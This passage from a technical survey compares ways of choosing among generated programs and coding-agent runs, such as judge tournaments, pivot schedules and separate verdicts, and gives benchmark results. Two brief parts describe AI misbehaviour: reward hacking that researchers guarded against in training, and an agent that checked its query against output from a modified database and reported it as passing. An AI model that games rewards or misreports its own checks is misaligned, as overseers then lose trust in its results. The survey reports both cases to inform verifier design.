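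The full method has much larger gains, but they include the effect of the revision step. On the 511 problems of LiveCodeBench v2, it raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 69.1% to 85.7%, while majority voting by behaviour reached 75.8%. On CodeContests, o1-mini solved 48.5% of the problems with S\*, and perfect selection from the same revised programs would have solved 58.2%. The selection step therefore succeeded on about 83% of the problems where at least one program was correct.

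Grouping by output doesn't separate a slow program from a fast one, because both give the same results on small inputs. Contest problems have time limits, so the slow program may fail the hidden tests. If both are in the winning group, S\* chooses between them at random.

Selecting the right program depends heavily on finding inputs that expose mistakes. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* uses an agent that studies how the candidates behave and searches for such inputs over several attempts. It reports improvements of up to 10–15% over existing methods on five sets of contest problems. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects programs without any judge calls. It compares how the programs behave on inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates inputs to reach new parts of the code. It reports matching or beating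 other selection methods in a fraction of the time and tokens.

### Comparing programs by reading them

The judge in V1-Infer, the Swiss-style method described earlier, reads the programs without running any code. Singh and colleagues compared V1-Infer with a baseline in which the same model rated each program alone on the same scale.

With 16 candidates per problem, V1-Infer raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on the 165 CodeContests problems from 66.06% to 73.33%, a gain of 12 problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score rose from 39.4% to 46.1%. On the 279 LiveCodeBench v5 problems, V1-Infer beat separate scoring by 8.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 4.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

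The improvement over a single attempt was largest on hard problems. On LiveCodeBench v6, one sample from GPT-OSS-20B solved 99.3% of the easy problems, which left almost nothing to gain. On the hard ones, one sample solved 40.2%, and V1-Infer with three comparisons per candidate solved 63.9%. Part of that 23.7-point gain comes from having 16 programs to choose from, and scoring each program separately would have captured some of it too.

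V1-Infer uses up to three times as many judge calls as separate scoring, so Singh and colleagues also compared the methods with equal numbers of model calls, though not equal numbers of tokens. A limit of 64 calls allows 32 programs to be written and rated once each with separate scoring, or 16 programs and 48 comparisons with V1-Infer. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, separate scoring averaged about 33% on the code benchmarks and V1-Infer about 45%.

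Separate scoring often failed because the judge gave too many programs the top rating. One problem asked for elements to be assigned to groups by divisibility. Only 4 of the 16 programs were correct, but 12 received 10 out of 10 when rated separately. Separate scoring returned one that checked every element against every group and exceeded the time limit. V1-Infer returned a faster program that checked only the divisors of each group's number. Running the programs on small inputs could have missed this difference, but a judge could see it in the code.

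In another example, only 1 of the 16 programs was correct. The problem was to maximise the number of active sections in a string of zeros and ones after at most one trade. When each program was rated on its own, the correct one received 8 out of 10 and an incorrect one received 10. In V1-Infer, the correct program won all its comparisons and finished with a score of 1.000. Both examples show how the method can succeed, but Singh and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

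V1-Infer also did better than recursive self-aggregation, which repeatedly gives the model four of its solutions and asks it to combine them. On LiveCodeBench v6, V1-Infer solved about 76% of the problems with 48 comparisons, more than self-aggregation did at any point in ten rounds. The share of problems with at least one correct program fell over those rounds, so merging lost correct programs that a selector could have returned.

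### Patches for real software

SWE-bench Lite has 300 issues from popular Python projects on GitHub. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each issue and then judge them. They gave the judge only the issue and the changed lines, without the rest of the code base, test results or a record of how the agent had worked.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared the same methods on this benchmark. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved in each study.

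| Method | Singh and colleagues | Kwok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 26.3 | 23.5 |
| Separate scores | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| V1-Infer | 33.3 | 31.0 |

In the first study, V1-Infer resolved 15 more issues than separate scoring. If the two methods had disagreed on 45 issues, the split would have been 30 to 15, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. In the second study, the lead was 1.3 percentage points, or about four issues. Comparing patches resolved more issues in both studies, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

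### Training one model to write and judge

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them at the same time, on 24,000 problems with known tests. They had to prevent two ways of getting rewards without learning to judge. The model could give every program a middling score, which would never be badly wrong, so they rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The model could also write empty programs, which were easy to recognise as incorrect, so they trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

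With two comparisons per candidate, this model solved 53.9% of LiveCodeBench v5, while a model trained the same way to score programs separately solved 47.4%. Learning to compare programs also seems to have made the model better at writing them. On CodeContests, its single attempts were correct 8.7 percentage points more often than after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of samples per problem.

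### The case for separate verdicts

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, judge each program separately instead of using matches or tests. They argue that matching outputs alone is not a meaningful way to compare contest programs, and that writing correct test generators and reference solutions is itself hard. Their model reads one program at a time and gives several independent verdicts on whether it is correct. The program with the most positive verdicts wins.

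The model was trained for this task on about 160,000 programs labelled by running tests. Its verdicts became about 89% accurate and took about 10,000 tokens each, because the model traced the program and looked for counterexamples. This accuracy isn't directly comparable to match accuracy, since a judge can score well on single programs partly by rejecting obviously bad ones.

The test set was AetherCode, with 456 problems from competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. With eight programs per problem, accuracy was about 43% with one verdict per program and about 48% with eight. About 54% of the problems had at least one correct program among the eight (pass@8), so even with eight verdicts the system failed on roughly one in nine of those. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge's ability limits the result more than the number of verdicts does.

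Eight verdicts on each of eight programs take 64 calls. That would be enough for a knockout with nine votes per match, but the study didn't test one, so it shows that separate verdicts can work well, not that they work better than matches. The study suggests pairwise comparison as a possible extension. In its preliminary experiments, adding unit tests to the verdicts improved the results.

A judge that assesses programs one at a time can reject every candidate, which a match cannot do. It can also explain what is wrong with a program, and the model can use that explanation to revise it. In the same study, repeatedly revising one program reached about 49% with 160,000 tokens per problem, while sampling several programs and choosing among them reached about 45%. Revision levelled off at about 55%. Combining 16 separate attempts with up to 16 rounds of revision each reached about 61%, using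 7.6 million tokens per problem. It may therefore be better to use some of the tokens meant for selection to fix programs instead.

Other systems score each candidate separately and try to make those scores more informative. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses a trained model that reads a patch and writes a simulated test report before predicting whether the patch works. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) scores unfinished agent runs against criteria that a model writes for the task. When runs tie, the model writes extra criteria, which addresses the problem of too many top ratings without any matches.

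### What the judge reads after a long agent run

A coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, often over many steps, so the record of a run can be far longer than the patch it produces. A judge comparing full records has to read two of them per match. Suppose a record has 50,000 tokens and a summary of it has 1,000. A knockout among 16 runs with eight votes per match takes 120 judge calls. Comparing full records would use 12 million tokens. Summarising each record once and comparing the summaries would use about 1 million, mostly to read the records for summarising.

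*Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among agent runs by recursive tournament voting. The model that ran the agent summarises each run, including its main ideas, its progress and what went wrong. It then compares the summaries in small groups, with several votes per group, and one run from each group advances until a single run remains.

Summaries led to better choices than full records for both models tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Kim, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of irrelevant detail in the full records. A summary could still leave out the step that made a run fail, because the model writes it without information about which step that was.

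They also tried groups of 16, 8, 4 and 2 with Gemini 3 Flash. Groups of two worked best, so their main experiments use an ordinary knockout with eight votes per match. But smaller groups also use more judge calls. With eight votes per group, comparing all sixteen runs together takes 8 calls and 128 summary readings, while comparing them in pairs takes 120 calls and 240 readings. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of comparing two at a time from the effect of making more judge calls.

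Other evidence favours larger groups. Buvanesh and colleagues got better results in mathematics and puzzles from groups of four than from pairs. The OPPO AI Agent Team, in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), found that judging a whole list of results together worked best for general agents.

Kim, Yang and colleagues report their largest gains from combining selection with revision. After 16 runs, a tournament picks the four best summaries. The agent then makes 16 new attempts guided by those summaries, and a second tournament picks the winner.

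| Benchmark | Model | One run (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 4.5 Opus | 70.9 | 77.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude 4.5 Opus | 47.0 | 59.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5 | 64.8 |

The second round solved some tasks that none of the first 16 runs had solved. Selection alone cannot do that, so these figures overstate what the tournament contributes.

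Summaries are also useful for training. When all runs in a group pass or all fail the tests, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares their summaries to reward cleaner work among passing runs or better progress among failing ones. It compares every pair when there are fewer than five runs and uses a Swiss-style schedule for larger groups.

### How often a judge picks the better run

Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better run in a pair, using 200 sampled runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and giving it the full records. It was right 74.7% of the time with one evaluation per pair and 77.5% with the average of 16. If all pairs had been equally hard and the errors independent, a majority of 16 votes would have been right about 98% of the time, so most of the errors must have persisted across repeated evaluations. Using three criteria (whether the run met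 the requirements, produced the right output and avoided errors) gave an accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them.

Ties were another problem, since a judge that gave whole-number scores rated both runs equally in 26.7% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues eliminate ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A model that gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5 then returns 4.4 instead of 4.

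In one example, two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. Both wrote a faster query and reported that it had passed a check. One agent had waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other had given up waiting, run the original query on a modified copy of the database, and used that output as its reference. This second agent's query failed the hidden test. A judge reading only the two final queries would have missed the difference in how the agents checked them.

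Even with the full records, a judge using whole scores from 1 to 5 tied the runs in 88 of 100 evaluations and preferred the correct one in the other 12. With averaged probabilities and a 20-level scale, it preferred the correct run in 77 and the incorrect one in 23. This is considerably better than the 56% accuracy that whole scores would give if a coin flip broke the ties.

A stronger judge also helps. When GPT-5.5 wrote the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash used it to score the runs, match accuracy was 80.1% with one evaluation and 81.2% with sixteen.

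### Pivot tournaments

Kwok and colleagues select the winner with what they call a probabilistic pivot tournament:

1. The system arranges the runs in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each run appears once in the first position and once in the second.
2. The runs with the best results become pivots.
3. The judge compares every other run with each pivot, and the pivots with one another, skipping pairs it has already compared.
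4. The run with the highest average preference wins.

The preference for run i over run j is 1/(1 + e^−(Rᵢ−Rⱼ)), where each score R is between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible gap counts as only 0.73 of a win. The formula is almost linear over this range, so the method ranks runs roughly by their average score margin. One narrow loss has little effect on a run's ranking, whereas in a knockout it would eliminate the run.

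Pivots resemble the anchor in ArenaRL, but the system chooses them from the leaders after a first round. To test the format, Kwok and colleagues collected 20 runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and compared several ways of choosing among the runs.

| Method | Pairs compared in total | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | – | 52.64 |
| V1-Infer, one comparison per run | 1,400 | 64.64 |
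| V1-Infer, three per run | 4,200 | 65.62 |
| V1-Infer, seven per run | 9,800 | 65.53 |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.83 |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.17 |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.13 |
| Round robin | 13,111 | 67.42 |

The schedule with the fewest comparisons used 11% as many as the round robin and achieved 81% of its gain. All the selection methods are within 2.8 points of one another, or between two and three tasks, so the ranking of the formats is uncertain. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that some selection is better than none.

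The main experiments used much smaller pools. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 made five runs per task, and selection raised its score from 83.1% to 86.5%, with pass@5 at 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, three models each contributed one run per issue. Their average score was 76.1%, selection reached 78.2%, and perfect selection would have reached 84.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, scored 76.8% on its own, so the tournament added only 1.4 points. It also needed 72 judge calls per issue, because it compared three pairs on three criteria and repeated each comparison eight times.

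A pivot tournament is nearly a round robin with so few runs. With three runs, the ring alone compares every pair. With five runs and two pivots, the method compares eight or nine of the ten pairs.

NVIDIA's recent models use the same method. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports that choosing among three runs per issue raised scores by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. With only three runs, the method compares every pair, so these are in effect round-robin results.

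An agent can also use matches during a run to choose its next action. Kwok and colleagues found that going from one candidate action per step to nine raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks, from 48.7% to 55.7%. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 49.8% to 54.3%. Choosing at each step can stop a mistake before later steps build on it, but the system has to judge a new set of candidates every time.
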